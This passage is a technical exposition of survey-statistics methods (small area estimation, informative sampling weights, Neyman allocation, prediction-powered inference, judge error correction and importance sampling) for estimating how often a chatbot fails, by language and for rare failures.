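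One conversation can contain both a fabricated citation and dangerous advice, so categories of failure are separate outcomes measured on the same conversations. A model can still link their rates, which improves estimates for rare categories as it does for rare languages, but it should allow for different kinds of failure occurring together.

Rao and Molina's basic unit-level model is the nested-error model, which Battese, Harter and Fuller introduced in 1988 to predict the area under crops in US counties from survey and satellite data:

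*y_ij* = *x_ij*′*b* + *v_i* + *e_ij*

Here *y_ij* is the outcome of conversation *j* in language *i*, *x_ij* contains its covariates, and *b* contains the regression coefficients shared by all languages. The language effect *v_i* raises or lowers every outcome in language *i*, and *e_ij* is the remaining variation between conversations. Both are normally distributed with mean zero and variances σ_v² and σ_e², respectively. The model suits numerical outcomes, such as a grader's severity score from 0 to 100. When the outcome is failure or success, analysts usually use *x_ij*′*b* + *v_i* as the linear predictor in a logistic regression.

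When the sample is a small part of each language's conversations, the predicted mean for a language is approximately

Predicted mean = *X̄_i*′*b* + γ_i × (*ȳ_i* − *x̄_i*′*b*), with γ_i = σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²/*n_i*)

where *X̄_i* is the average of the covariates over all conversations in the language, *x̄_i* and *ȳ_i* are sample averages, and *n_i* is the number of sampled conversations. The first term is the regression's prediction. The second moves it towards the language's own data, and moves it further when the language has more data or when languages differ more from one another.

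For example, suppose σ_v² is 25, σ_e² is 100, the regression predicts a severity of 30 for Welsh, and the sampled Welsh conversations have an average severity of 50. With four Welsh conversations, γ_i is 0.5 and the predicted mean is 40. With 100 conversations, the predicted mean is 49.2, and with none it is 30. Statisticians call this borrowing strength, because the data from all the languages determine the regression coefficients and the two variances. Analysts nearly always have to estimate the variances from the data, and the predictor is then called the empirical best linear unbiased predictor, or EBLUP.

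The EBLUP assumes that the sample follows the same model as the population. It does not use sampling weights, so it is not design-consistent unless all units within an area have the same inclusion probability. If the evaluator oversampled suspicious conversations in every language, every language's average is too high, and so is the regression's prediction. Moving the Welsh average towards the prediction makes it less noisy, but the prediction has the same bias, and adding more languages does not reduce it.

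Rao and Molina also cover area-level models, which use each area's weighted direct estimate as the data. *Unifying area and unit-level small area estimation through calibration* (2024) notes that these models are design-consistent as an area's sample grows, because the direct estimates include the weights. However, the analyst has to supply a variance for each direct estimate. For a language with no observed failures, the usual variance formula gives zero, and the model would treat a failure rate of zero as exactly known. Unit-level models avoid this problem but need some other way to account for selection.

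### Putting weights into the area model

Pseudo-likelihood does not carry over directly to the nested-error model. All conversations in a language share the unknown *v_i*, so the likelihood is an integral over the values that *v_i* could take. The logarithm of that integral is not a sum over conversations, so there are no separate contributions to weight. The usual extension applies weights at two levels:

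Pseudo-log-likelihood = sum over sampled areas of *w_i* × log ∫ exp(sum over sampled units of *w_j|i* × log f(*y_ij* | *v*)) φ(*v*) d*v*

The weight *w_i* comes from selecting areas, *w_j|i* comes from selecting units within an area, and φ is the distribution of the area effects. A laboratory that sampled customers and then conversations would have to give outsiders both weights, because their product is generally not enough.

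Scaling the weights changes the estimates from a multilevel model, though not those from a single-level model. In *Unit Level Modeling of Survey Data for Small Area Estimation Under Informative Sampling* (2019), an earlier version of their review, Parker and colleagues list four conventions for scaling the within-area weights and find no single best one. They also cite work by Korn and Graubard showing that any scaling can bias the estimated variances badly. The later version adds Slud's result that, when selection is informative both between and within areas, no existing method estimates the variances consistently from these two sets of weights alone. This is a serious weakness for small areas, because the variances determine how much strength each area borrows from the others.

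You and Rao proposed a simpler correction in 2002, the pseudo-EBLUP. It keeps the form of the EBLUP but replaces the sample averages with weighted averages and estimates the coefficients from weighted equations:

Predicted mean = *X̄_i*′*b_w* + γ_iw × (*ȳ_iw* − *x̄_iw*′*b_w*), with γ_iw = σ_v² / (σ_v² + δ_i²σ_e²)

The quantity δ_i² is the sum of the squared weights after the analyst scales them to sum to 1 within the area. With equal weights it is 1/*n_i*, as in the EBLUP. Suppose the sample contains ten Welsh conversations, five with a weight of 2 and five with a weight of 198. Then δ_i² is 0.196, so the ten conversations count as about five equally weighted ones. With the variances above, γ_iw is 0.56, compared with 0.71 for ten equally weighted conversations, so the predictor depends less on the Welsh data when a few large weights dominate them.

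The pseudo-EBLUP requires weights for the sampled units and the population average of the covariates in each area. It is design-consistent, and if the weights in each area sum to the area's population, the area estimates add up to a standard survey estimate of the overall total. A developer's failure rates by language would then agree with its headline rate. But design consistency is a property of large samples within each area, and small areas do not have them. You and Rao also derived the predictor under the assumption that selection is ignorable, so the weights protect against informative selection, but the model does not include it.

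For binary outcomes, some analysts instead replace each area's sample size with an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise. They multiply it by the weighted failure rate to get an effective number of failures, then fit an ordinary binomial model. Leslie Kish's formula calculates the effective size from the weights alone, as the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. For the running example it gives 510. The variance of the weighted estimate actually corresponds to a simple random sample of about 1,500, because the evaluator oversampled the group where most of the failures are. An interval based on 510 would therefore be about 1.7 times too wide. It is better to calculate the variance from the actual design when possible.

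### Putting the selection probability into the model

Verret, Rao and Hidiroglou (2015), in *Model-based small area estimation under informative sampling*, add a function of the selection probability to the nested-error model as another covariate:

*y_ij* = *x_ij*′*b* + *d* × g(*p_ij*) + *v_i* + *e_ij*

Here *p_ij* is the probability of selecting unit *j* within area *i*, *g* is a function that the analyst chooses, and *d* is its coefficient. If outcomes are related to selection only through this probability and the other covariates, a model that holds for the sample also holds for the population. The analyst can then compute the ordinary EBLUP or the pseudo-EBLUP with existing software. The extra covariate may also improve predictions by explaining some of the variation in outcomes.

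The method requires the population average of g(*p_ij*) in each area, which limits the choice of function. In the running example, a straight line through the two groups' expected failure rates is

Failure rate = −0.00103 + 0.402 × π

where π is the inclusion probability. The analyst knows that π averages 0.01 over the log, because the evaluator sampled 1,000 of 100,000 conversations. Substituting 0.01 gives 0.299%, and she does not need to know the group sizes. If she used the weight instead of the probability, she would get the same answer, but only if she knew that the average weight over the whole log is 196.04.

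A straight line fits perfectly here because there are only two inclusion probabilities. With many different probabilities, a poorly chosen shape for g can leave much of the bias uncorrected. Verret and colleagues suggest fitting the model without g and plotting the residuals against several candidate functions. *Local polynomial estimation for a small area mean under informative sampling* instead estimates a smooth function of the probability from the data. Either way, the analyst can check the function only over the range of probabilities in the sample. Units with very low probabilities are scarce in the sample, although they make up most of the population in the running example.

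### Predicting the unsampled units

Pfeffermann and Sverchkov (2007), in *Small Area Estimation under Informative Probability Sampling of Areas and Within the Selected Areas*, object to both ways of putting selection into the model. The design variables may be unavailable or too numerous, and the weights may not summarize them adequately. Their method starts from the difference between the sample and population distributions, and adds the sample-complement distribution, which is the distribution of outcomes among the units left out of the sample:

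f_c(*y* | *x*) = E_s(*w* − 1 | *y*, *x*) × f_s(*y* | *x*) / E_s(*w* − 1 | *x*)

The subscript *s* refers to the sample and *c* to its complement. Everything on the right-hand side is a property of the sampled units, so the analyst can estimate it without a separate model for the population. Each sampled unit represents *w* units including itself, or *w* − 1 unsampled ones.

In the running example without the flag, the average weight is 2.975 among the sampled failures and 100 across the whole sample. The failure rate among unsampled conversations is then (2.975 − 1) × 0.1005 / (100 − 1), or 0.2005%. This rate gives 198.5 failures among the 99,000 unsampled conversations. Adding the 100.5 failures in the sample again gives a total of 299.

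For small areas, the analyst fits the nested-error model to the sampled outcomes and a second model to their weights. Pfeffermann and Sverchkov mainly use weights whose average is proportional to exp(*x*′*a* + *cy*), where *a* and *c* are coefficients. When the sample is a small part of the area, the correction adds *c*σ_e² to the ordinary prediction for each unsampled unit. If the evaluator favoured severe conversations, so that the weight falls by about 5% for each additional point of severity, *c* is −0.05. With σ_e² at 100, the correction lowers each prediction by five points. If the weights are unrelated to severity given the covariates, *c* and the correction are both zero.

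The method also covers areas with no sampled units, whose individual means design-based estimation cannot estimate. If the sampler favoured areas with high outcomes, the unsampled areas have below-average effects, and the predictor uses the area weights to estimate how far below. A developer that tested its chatbot only in languages where users had complained would need this kind of correction for the other languages, and would need to know each language's probability of selection.

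The method needs weights only for the sampled areas and units, but it depends on two models being correct. The analyst can test both models on the sample, although an area with five observations provides little data for the tests.

Pfeffermann and Sverchkov evaluated the method on simulated populations of 50 areas. They selected 30 areas with probabilities related to the area effects, then drew 5, 25 or 50 units from each with probabilities related to the outcomes, and repeated this 10,000 times. Ignoring selection caused large biases in both sampled and unsampled areas. Weighted estimates were approximately unbiased in sampled areas with at least 25 observations, but biased for unsampled areas. The new predictor was essentially unbiased in both, and its confidence intervals had almost exactly the intended coverage. It also did as well as the EBLUP when selection was not informative. But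 the simulated data followed the models the method assumes, so these results show how it performs under favourable conditions.

They also applied the correction to a US health survey that covered 81 of 3,138 counties. For women, it raised the predicted average body mass index in the unsampled counties by 0.47, and the share of those counties above the threshold for overweight rose from 2.84% to 9.2%. When, instead of applying the correction, they added the three population totals used to select the counties to the model, the share was 5.56%. Both approaches are reasonable, and there is no complete count to show which was closer.

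### Scores and thresholds

The health survey shows that a small shift in the average can greatly change the share above a threshold. An evaluator faces the same problem if she grades conversations for severity from 0 to 100 and wants to know the share above 60. She cannot get that share by comparing a language's predicted mean with 60, because conversations vary around the mean.

Guadarrama, Molina and Rao (2016), in *Small area estimation of general parameters under complex sampling designs*, developed the pseudo empirical best method for such quantities. Their own interest was in poverty rates, which are the shares of people below an income threshold. The method predicts the average of any function h(*y*) over an area:

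Estimate = (1/*N_i*) × (sum of h(*y*) over sampled units + sum of E[h(*y*) | *ȳ_iw*] over unsampled units)

The unweighted version of the method conditions on the area's ordinary sample mean. Guadarrama and colleagues condition on its weighted mean *ȳ_iw* instead. Under the nested-error model, the outcome of an unsampled unit then has a normal distribution with these parameters:

Mean = *x_ij*′*b* + γ_iw × (*ȳ_iw* − *x̄_iw*′*b*)
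Variance = σ_v² × (1 − γ_iw) + σ_e²

Suppose this mean is 40 for every unsampled Welsh conversation. With γ_iw at 0.56, the variance is 111, and about 2.9% of them have a severity above 60. If informative selection had raised the estimated mean by five points, the estimated share would be 7.7%. For more complicated functions, the analyst simulates outcomes from the normal distribution and averages the results.

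This method requires weights for the sampled units and covariates for every unit in the population. A developer can usually extract covariates such as length and language from its log, but an outsider cannot. Guadarrama and colleagues point out that in this setting the augmented model would also need selection probabilities for all the unsampled units, because the area average of g is no longer enough. In their simulations, the weighted method had much less bias than the unweighted one under informative selection, and it compared well when selection was not informative. For an ordinary average, the weighted method is nearly the same as the pseudo-EBLUP when the sample is a small part of the area.

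The method reduces the bias from informative selection but does not necessarily remove it, and it depends more heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution than the other corrections do. The model would fit badly if many severity scores were zero and a few were very high. A model that describes the most severe conversations poorly can still give a good estimate of the mean, but not of the share of conversations above a high threshold.

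### How the corrections compare

Verret and colleagues compared several corrections in a simulation. They generated populations from a nested-error model, selected units from every area with unequal probabilities, and varied how strongly those probabilities were related to the outcomes. The paper on local polynomial estimation later reused this set-up with 15 small areas.

Informative selection strongly affected the bias and mean squared error of the ordinary EBLUP. The pseudo-EBLUP did significantly better with the same model, and improved further when the model included a suitable function of the selection probability as a covariate. The ordinary EBLUP with that covariate performed extremely well on both measures, provided the function was well chosen. Pfeffermann and Sverchkov's predictor also had little bias, but its mean squared error was significantly larger than that of the predictors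 with the added covariate. These results favour adding the covariate when the analyst knows roughly how outcomes vary with the selection probability.

The 2019 version of the review by Parker and colleagues contains a more realistic test. They took about 120,000 responses from Minnesota to the 2014 American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau, and treated them as a complete population. From it they drew 50 samples of 10,000, selecting people with probability proportional to their original survey weights, which made the samples informative. They then estimated the proportion of people in poverty in each of the state's 87 counties and compared the estimates with the known proportions:

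| Estimator | Mean squared error | Absolute bias | Coverage of 95% intervals | Computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted county average | 0.0050 | 0.0322 | 41% | – |
| Horvitz-Thompson | 0.0044 | 0.0063 | 77% | – |
| Pseudo-likelihood with poststratification | 0.0017 | 0.0089 | 86% | 107 |
| Regression on the weights | 0.0017 | 0.0256 | 89% | 6,627 |
| Separate models for outcomes and weights | 0.0009 | 0.0172 | 94% | 407 |

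Weighting removed most of the bias but barely reduced the mean squared error, because the county samples were small and the weights added noise. The three models cut the error by using data from other counties to help estimate each county's proportion. The last model, a Bayesian extension of Pfeffermann and Sverchkov's method, had the smallest error and the best coverage. The pseudo-likelihood model had about half that model's bias and was the only one of the three to improve on Horvitz-Thompson in nearly every county, but its 95% intervals missed the true proportion 14% of the time.

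This ranking seems to contradict Verret and colleagues, who found a larger error for Pfeffermann and Sverchkov's approach than for a model that includes the selection probability. But the two studies differ too much to compare directly. Poverty is a binary outcome, while the nested-error model is for continuous ones. The regression on the weights also left out age, race and sex, which the pseudo-likelihood model included, so the missing covariates may explain part of its larger bias. A safer conclusion is that each correction did better than ignoring selection, and that the best one depends on the data and on whether the user cares more about bias or total error.

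An evaluator who wants one overall failure rate should probably prioritize low bias, because biases in the same direction do not cancel when she combines the languages. If she wants to rank the languages, total error matters more. Neither simulation covers outcomes as rare as the 0.1% failure rate among unflagged conversations. Poverty is common enough that most county samples contain some poor people, but for most languages the evaluator's sample would contain no unflagged failures, so the estimates for those languages would come almost entirely from the model.

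### Corrections that do not need known probabilities

Pseudo-likelihood, the pseudo-EBLUP, the augmented model, Pfeffermann and Sverchkov's predictor and the pseudo empirical best method all use known selection probabilities. Some Bayesian methods in the review by Parker and colleagues also model these probabilities, but they still need the sampled units' probabilities as data.

The ordinary nested-error model and poststratification do not need selection probabilities, but they require selection to be ignorable given the covariates. Poststratification also requires the number of units in the population for each combination of covariates, or cell. With 40 languages, ten topics and a yes/no flag, there are 800 cells, and a sample of 1,000 conversations would leave many of them empty. Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little therefore combined poststratification with a multilevel logistic regression,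 which uses data from across the cells to estimate each one, including the empty ones. The calculation is the same for volunteered logs as for a random sample, but nobody controlled the selection of volunteered logs, so the analyst has to argue that people who shared them had the same failure rate as others in the same cell.

In an intermediate case, the evaluator draws a random sample but some of the selected users refuse to share their conversations. *Small area estimation under informative sampling and not missing at random nonresponse* extends Pfeffermann and Sverchkov's method to this case by multiplying each known sampling probability by an estimated probability of response. If users who experienced a failure were less likely to share, the response model would have to include the outcome, which the evaluator doesn't see for users who refused.

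## What can evaluators conclude when they sample by a recorded random rule?

An evaluator who owns a pool of prompts or logs can set the selection probabilities herself. She writes a rule that gives every item some chance of selection, applies it with a random number generator, and records the probabilities before anyone grades the sample. The rule can use a classifier's flag, a score or any other information she has in advance, and it can heavily favour likely failures. The weights correct for this on average, whatever causes the failures, so the choice of rule affects only the precision of the estimate. She has to grade every item the rule selects, because otherwise the recorded probabilities are no longer the true ones.

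### Dividing the labels between groups

A label is one grader's verdict on one item, and labels are usually what the evaluator is short of. In the running example she has 1,000 labels to divide between the flagged and unflagged conversations. If a group has *N_h* conversations, *n_h* labels and a standard deviation of outcomes *S_h*, its contribution to the variance of the estimated total is roughly *N_h*²*S_h*²/*n_h*. The best division is the one where moving a label from one group to the other no longer helps, which gives Neyman allocation:

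*n_h* proportional to *N_h* × *S_h*, where *S_h* = √(*p_h* × (1 − *p_h*)) for a failure rate *p_h*

This product is 1,000 × 0.4 = 400 for the flagged group and 99,000 × 0.0316 = 3,129 for the unflagged group. The flagged group should therefore get 113 of the 1,000 labels.

| Division of 1,000 labels | Flagged | Unflagged | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 10 | about 990 | 0.17 |
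| Proportional to group size | 10 | 990 | 0.16 |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 0.14 |
| Neyman | 113 | 887 | 0.11 |
| Neyman, with the unflagged rate guessed at one in a million | 802 | 198 | 0.22 |

The Neyman design samples flagged conversations at about 13 times the rate of unflagged ones, but most labels still go to the unflagged group, where failures are rare, because that group is so large. The design also requires knowing the failure rates that the evaluator is trying to estimate. The last row shows that if she is too confident in the classifier, her estimate is still unbiased but less precise than one from a simple random sample.

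*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) reports the same risk in estimating the accuracy of CLIP, an image classifier, on a range of tasks. The researchers formed ten groups using predictions of where the classifier would be right. Stratified sampling cut the mean squared error about tenfold on one task and not at all on another. Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than simple random sampling, but it consistently did as well or better when the predictions came from a stronger model and had been calibrated. The researchers recommended proportional allocation as the default, which is sensible for benchmarks where the model fails many items but gains almost nothing in the running example.

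*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to models that write free text. A smaller surrogate model answers each question ten times, and the evaluator groups questions by how much the answers differ in meaning. The evaluator then uses the surrogate's consistency within each group in place of the unknown *S_h*. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping and any allocation that gives each group at least one label, even if the surrogate predicts the target model's errors poorly.

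With 70 labels, Liu and colleagues' method reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling. On four benchmarks it needed 15% to 28% fewer labels for the same precision, with an average saving of 22.9%. These gains are modest partly because the method adds a constant of 0.75 to a proxy that can never exceed 0.5, so no group's sampling rate can be much more than 1.67 times another's. But the main constraint seems to be the groups themselves, because in one set of tests even an allocation based on the true standard deviations reduced the error by only 17.2%, compared with 16.3% for the method's own allocation.

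Liu and colleagues also tried giving every question its own selection probability and weight. This did no better than uniform sampling, because the surrogate was often confident on questions that were hard for the target model. Those questions had low selection probabilities, so the few that were sampled had very large weights.

### Sampling in proportion to a score

Individual selection probabilities can work well with a better score. The natural rule is to sample each conversation in proportion to its predicted probability of failure, but this is more aggressive than it looks. Suppose the evaluator draws conversations one at a time, with replacement, and *q* is a conversation's chance of selection at each draw. If the pool contains *T* failures, the variance of the estimated total from one draw is

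(sum of 1/*q* over the failures) − *T*²

Under uniform sampling *q* is 1/*N*, so the sum is *N* × *T*. Suppose instead that *q* is proportional to a perfectly calibrated score *s*, meaning that a share *s* of the conversations with score *s* fail. The scores then add up to *T*, so *q* is *s*/*T* and each failure contributes *T*/*s*. A group of *N_s* conversations with score *s* contains *N_s* × *s* failures, so it contributes *N_s* × *T*. The sum over all groups is again *N* × *T*, so the evaluator gains nothing over uniform sampling.

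The variance is smallest when *q* is proportional to the square root of the calibrated score. In the running example, sampling in proportion to the failure probabilities would put 669 labels in the flagged group and give a standard deviation of 0.17 points, the same as a simple random sample. Sampling in proportion to their square roots would put 125 labels there and reduce the standard deviation to 0.11 points, nearly the Neyman result.

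Pinterest uses score-based sampling to measure how often users see content that violates its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws a new sample every day, with probability proportional to an item's views multiplied by a classifier's risk score. A language model labels the sampled items, and the estimator reweights them to represent all of the day's views. In a year of production, adding the score to the sampling rule made violations 6 to 11.4 times as common in the sample, depending on the policy.

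They tested how strongly to favour risky items in a simulation with 10,000 labels and a violation rate of about 0.5%, raising the score to different powers:

| Power of the score | Violations in the sample | Effective sample size | Interval width (power 1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (views only) | 0.5% | 10,000 | about 1.85 |
| 1 | 1.9% | about 4,300 | 1 |
| 2 | – | about 800 | about 0.85 |
| 4 | 20% | about 100 | 2.9 |

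Using the score itself improves on using views alone here because the score is not a calibrated probability. It averages 0.2 for harmless items and 0.8 for violations, a much smaller gap than the one between their true risks. When the score is raised to the fourth power, a few harmless-looking items with very large weights dominate the estimate, even though violations make up a fifth of the sample.

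The effective sample sizes, calculated with Kish's formula, help to detect extreme weights but are again a poor guide to precision. The power of 2 gives a fifth of the effective size that the power of 1 gives, yet its interval is narrower. When Dobi and colleagues made the classifier much worse at separating violations from other items, the estimate remained essentially unbiased and the effective size hardly changed, but the interval widened by 63% because the sample contained fewer violations. Pinterest therefore also monitors the number of violations in each sample.

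Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine groups with scores. They divide the labels between groups in proportion to size, then sample by score within each group. One of their datasets, from a classifier in production, resembles the running example, with 342,035 items and an error rate of 0.44%. With 500 labels, groups alone reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 2.57 compared with random sampling, scores alone by 4.18, and the combination by 6.32. With 2,500 labels, scores alone did slightly better than the combination. On a small medical dataset, scores alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combination did 1.65 times better. The power to which they raised the score varied between datasets and came from a search over several values, so an evaluator who must choose it before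 seeing any labels may gain less.

Some recent methods of this kind use a separate weighted coin flip to decide whether to label each item, so the number of labels is random. Skalnes and Oberst replace the coin flips with a fixed-size design that has the same inclusion probabilities, and show that in large samples the estimate's variance is never higher than with coin flips.

### Grading everything cheaply, then correcting

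An evaluator can also have a language model judge the whole pool and use its verdicts as the predictions in the difference estimator, the simplest model-assisted method. For any recorded random rule, the formula is:

Difference estimate = (mean prediction over the pool) + (1/*N*) × (sum of (*y* − prediction)/*π* over the sampled units)

The second term is the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the average prediction error. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) states that the estimate is unbiased regardless of how good the predictions are. The predictions must not depend on the labelled sample, so an evaluator who trains the judge on her own labels has to split the sample.

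Suppose a judge reads all 100,000 conversations and marks 768 as failures. It catches 269 of the 299 real failures and wrongly marks 499 other conversations. The judge alone gives a failure rate of 0.768%. If humans also grade a simple random sample of 1,000 conversations, evaluators can correct the judge's rate by adding the human failure rate minus the judge's failure rate in that sample. Over repeated samples, the correction averages −0.469 percentage points and the estimate averages 0.299%, the true rate.

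However, the standard deviation is 0.23 points, compared with 0.17 without the judge. The variance depends on how often the judge and the humans disagree. They disagree on 529 conversations, while only 299 contain failures. A judge that is right 99.5% of the time can therefore make the estimate less precise when failures are rare. Fogliato and colleagues saw this on some of their tasks with uncalibrated predictions.

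A better version multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor λ:

Estimate = (human failure rate in the sample) + λ × (judge's rate in the pool − judge's rate in the sample)

The best λ here is 0.35, which lowers the standard deviation to 0.14. But a random sample of 1,000 contains only about three failures, too few to estimate λ well, so the value would have to come from earlier data.

The judge is more useful for choosing which conversations humans grade. If the evaluator treats marked and unmarked conversations as two groups and uses Neyman allocation, humans grade 175 marked and 825 unmarked conversations, and the standard deviation falls to 0.065. Adding the difference estimator changes nothing, because the judge gives every conversation in a group the same verdict. Evaluators still need to treat the interval with care, because 78% of such samples contain none of the 30 failures that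 the judge missed.

Machine learning researchers know the difference estimator as prediction-powered inference, or PPI. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the two have the same formula for a mean. She also shows that PPI++, the version with λ, is the generalized regression estimator from survey statistics. She thinks PPI researchers have not fully acknowledged this, although the original paper, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), says that its mean estimator is the difference estimator. PPI also extends the difference estimator to many other quantities and comes with accessible software.

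The difference in origin matters when the sample is not a simple random one. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that standard PPI assumes every item is equally likely to have a label. With the original sample of 500 flagged and 500 unflagged conversations, and a judge that marks no failures, standard PPI would estimate a failure rate of 10.05%. The weighted form in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) avoids this error.

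*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses the same idea to derive a formula for the number of human ratings needed. Suppose an evaluator wants the precision of 200 human ratings, and the judge's ratings explain 70% of the variance in the human ones. She needs 65 human ratings if the judge rates 2,000 items, and about 92 if it rates 400. However many items the judge rates, she needs at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60. In the running example, the judge explains 31% of the variance, so under simple random sampling it can reduce the number of human ratings by at most about a third.

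### Leaving out the correction

An estimate that uses only the surrogate's predictions has almost no sampling variance in a large pool, but it has the surrogate's bias. Its mean squared error is lower than the difference estimate's when that bias is smaller than the standard error of the correction. For the judge above, this holds with fewer than about 240 human labels in a simple random sample.

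An evaluator cannot use those labels to check whether the surrogate's bias is smaller than the standard error of the correction, because she cannot reliably measure a bias that small with them. Evidence that the surrogate is good enough has to come from other data.

Pinterest's second system gets this evidence from the first. In *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) divide a classifier's scores into buckets and use the labelled sample of all traffic to estimate the rate of a content category in each bucket. For each experiment, the system counts the views in each bucket and applies those rates, without labelling anything from that experiment. It covers about 250 experimental groups a day, more than 20 times as many as the same budget could cover if each group were labelled.

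In about 300 audits, the system's 95% interval contained the estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time. Some shortfall is expected because the direct estimates are noisy too. The agreement was weaker in one experiment that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, which removed items with high scores in two categories. Direct labelling gave reductions of 0.70 and 0.31 percentage points, while the surrogate gave reductions about 50% larger, at 1.03 and 0.49. In one group, the surrogate's estimate of 0.87% fell outside the direct estimate's interval of 0.91% to 1.11%. Noise may explain part of the gap, but removing items by score is also likely to change what the score means.

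In another experiment, direct labelling gave rates of 3.83% and 3.67%, a difference that could easily have been chance. The surrogate method gave the same 0.16-point reduction, but so consistently from day to day that the *p*-value was below 0.001. However, the method used the same bucket rates every day. If those rates were wrong for one of the groups, the error would also be consistent from day to day, and the *p*-value would not reveal it.

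Comparisons are safer than absolute rates only if the surrogate makes the same errors for both groups being compared. Mozer shows that when an analyst applies one pooled correction to two groups, the estimated difference is biased by the gap between the groups' average prediction errors, and that more labels do not reduce this bias. A judge that is more lenient towards one of two models would cause this bias.

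Relying on the surrogate alone is probably worth the risk for routine comparisons that recur often, are easy to reverse and face regular audits on similar traffic. It is hard to justify for a failure rate that will support a decision to release a model, where a few hundred human labels are a small expense compared with the harm from an undetected error.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Everything so far assumes that the labels in the sample are correct. If a language model supplies them, as at Pinterest, its errors bias the estimate however well the evaluator draws the sample. The usual remedy is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed in 1978 for screening tests. Let *r* be the share of real failures that the grader catches (its sensitivity), and *f* the share of other items that it wrongly marks (one minus its specificity). The measured rate *p* mixes correct and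 false detections:

*p* = *r* × (true rate) + *f* × (1 − true rate), so true rate = (*p* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*)

The judge in the running example has *r* = 0.90, *f* = 0.005 and *p* = 0.00768, so the corrected rate is 0.00268/0.895, or 0.299%. But this rate is very sensitive to *f*. If the evaluator believed that *f* was 0.003, she would get 0.52%, and if she believed it was 0.008, she would get a negative failure rate. Testing the judge on 1,000 conversations without failures would estimate *f* with a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. That becomes 0.25 percentage points in the corrected rate, which is nearly as large as the rate itself.

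This is a general problem with rare failures. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a classifier was right on 91 of 94 negative cases. That is good by ordinary standards, but the correction still gives zero or less whenever the measured rate is below 3.2%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when *r* is close to *f*. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge reported no failures in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, and no formula can recover a failure rate from a grader that marks nothing.

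The correction also requires *r* and *f* to be the grader's error rates on the pool, but evaluators often measure them on a convenient validation set. If high-risk items are harder to judge, the error rates on the two sets will differ. Dobi and colleagues therefore send humans a random subsample drawn under the same design and weight it in the same way. An evaluator with such a subsample can replace the correction with the difference estimator, which does not need constant error rates.

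Both methods assume the human verdict is correct. In Pinterest's tests against expert labels, a majority vote of three human reviewers scored about three points higher than a single reviewer on F1, a combined measure of missed and false detections. Single reviewers therefore make mistakes, and random sampling does not correct them.

### Outside the pool

A sampling rule may accidentally give some items no chance of selection, for example if the classifier fails to score them or the evaluator samples only above a cutoff. Pinterest's system fills in missing scores and adds a small constant to every score, so that every item viewed that day has some chance of selection. The difference estimator protects only partly against such exclusions, because it uses the judge's predictions for the excluded items without correcting them. If the rule excludes 2% of a pool and nothing is known about those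 items, the possible failure rates span a range of two percentage points, which is several times the failure rate in the running example.

The guarantee also applies only to the pool of questions the evaluator sampled from. Liu and colleagues state that they estimate benchmark accuracy, not generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider universe of questions. If an evaluator graded all 198 questions in one of their benchmarks and the model got 90% right, the design-based margin of error would be zero, while the standard error for generalized accuracy would be about two percentage points. PPI usually estimates generalized accuracy, but its margin of error is valid only if the questions resemble random draws from that wider universe.

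These conclusions generally do not hold for future traffic. Suppose the share of flagged conversations rises from 1% to 2% next month, while the failure rates among flagged and unflagged conversations stay the same. The overall failure rate would rise from 0.299% to 0.498%, a change much larger than the sampling error of a good design. If the evaluator can predict the new shares, she can reweight her results. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) reweights on many characteristics at once, giving more weight to the kinds of labelled items that are more common in the target population.

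Reweighting assumes that items with the same recorded characteristics fail equally often in the sampled pool and in next month's traffic. The random draw doesn't support this assumption, because the pool itself is not a random sample from a population that includes next month's traffic. Pinterest largely avoids the problem by drawing a new sample every day, but a developer that has not yet released its model has no traffic to sample.

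## How are failures too rare for direct sampling estimated?

Suppose a chatbot fails once in 10 million conversations. An evaluator who grades a million randomly chosen conversations has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. But ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*), so one failure per 10 million messages would mean about 250 failures a day.

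A sample with no failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If the rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random trials contain no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After a million conversations without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in a million, which is 30 times the true rate in this example. Measuring the rate takes far more conversations than bounding it. The relative standard error is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures seen, so a relative standard error of 10% requires 100 failures, or a billion conversations in this example.

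Oversampling suspicious conversations helps only if the pool contains enough failures. But an evaluator with access to the model can also generate new responses. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a known probability for each, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole response. The evaluator can therefore calculate the probability of any response to a prompt, but she does not know which responses are failures.

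### Drawing from a model that fails more often

In importance sampling, the evaluator draws responses from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weights each failure to undo the alteration. Write *p*(*y*) for the probability of response *y* under the original model and *q*(*y*) for its probability under the altered one. Let *h*(*y*) be 1 if the response is a failure and 0 otherwise. With *k* responses drawn from the altered model:

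Importance-sampling estimate = (1/*k*) × (sum of *h*(*y*) × *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*) over the drawn responses)

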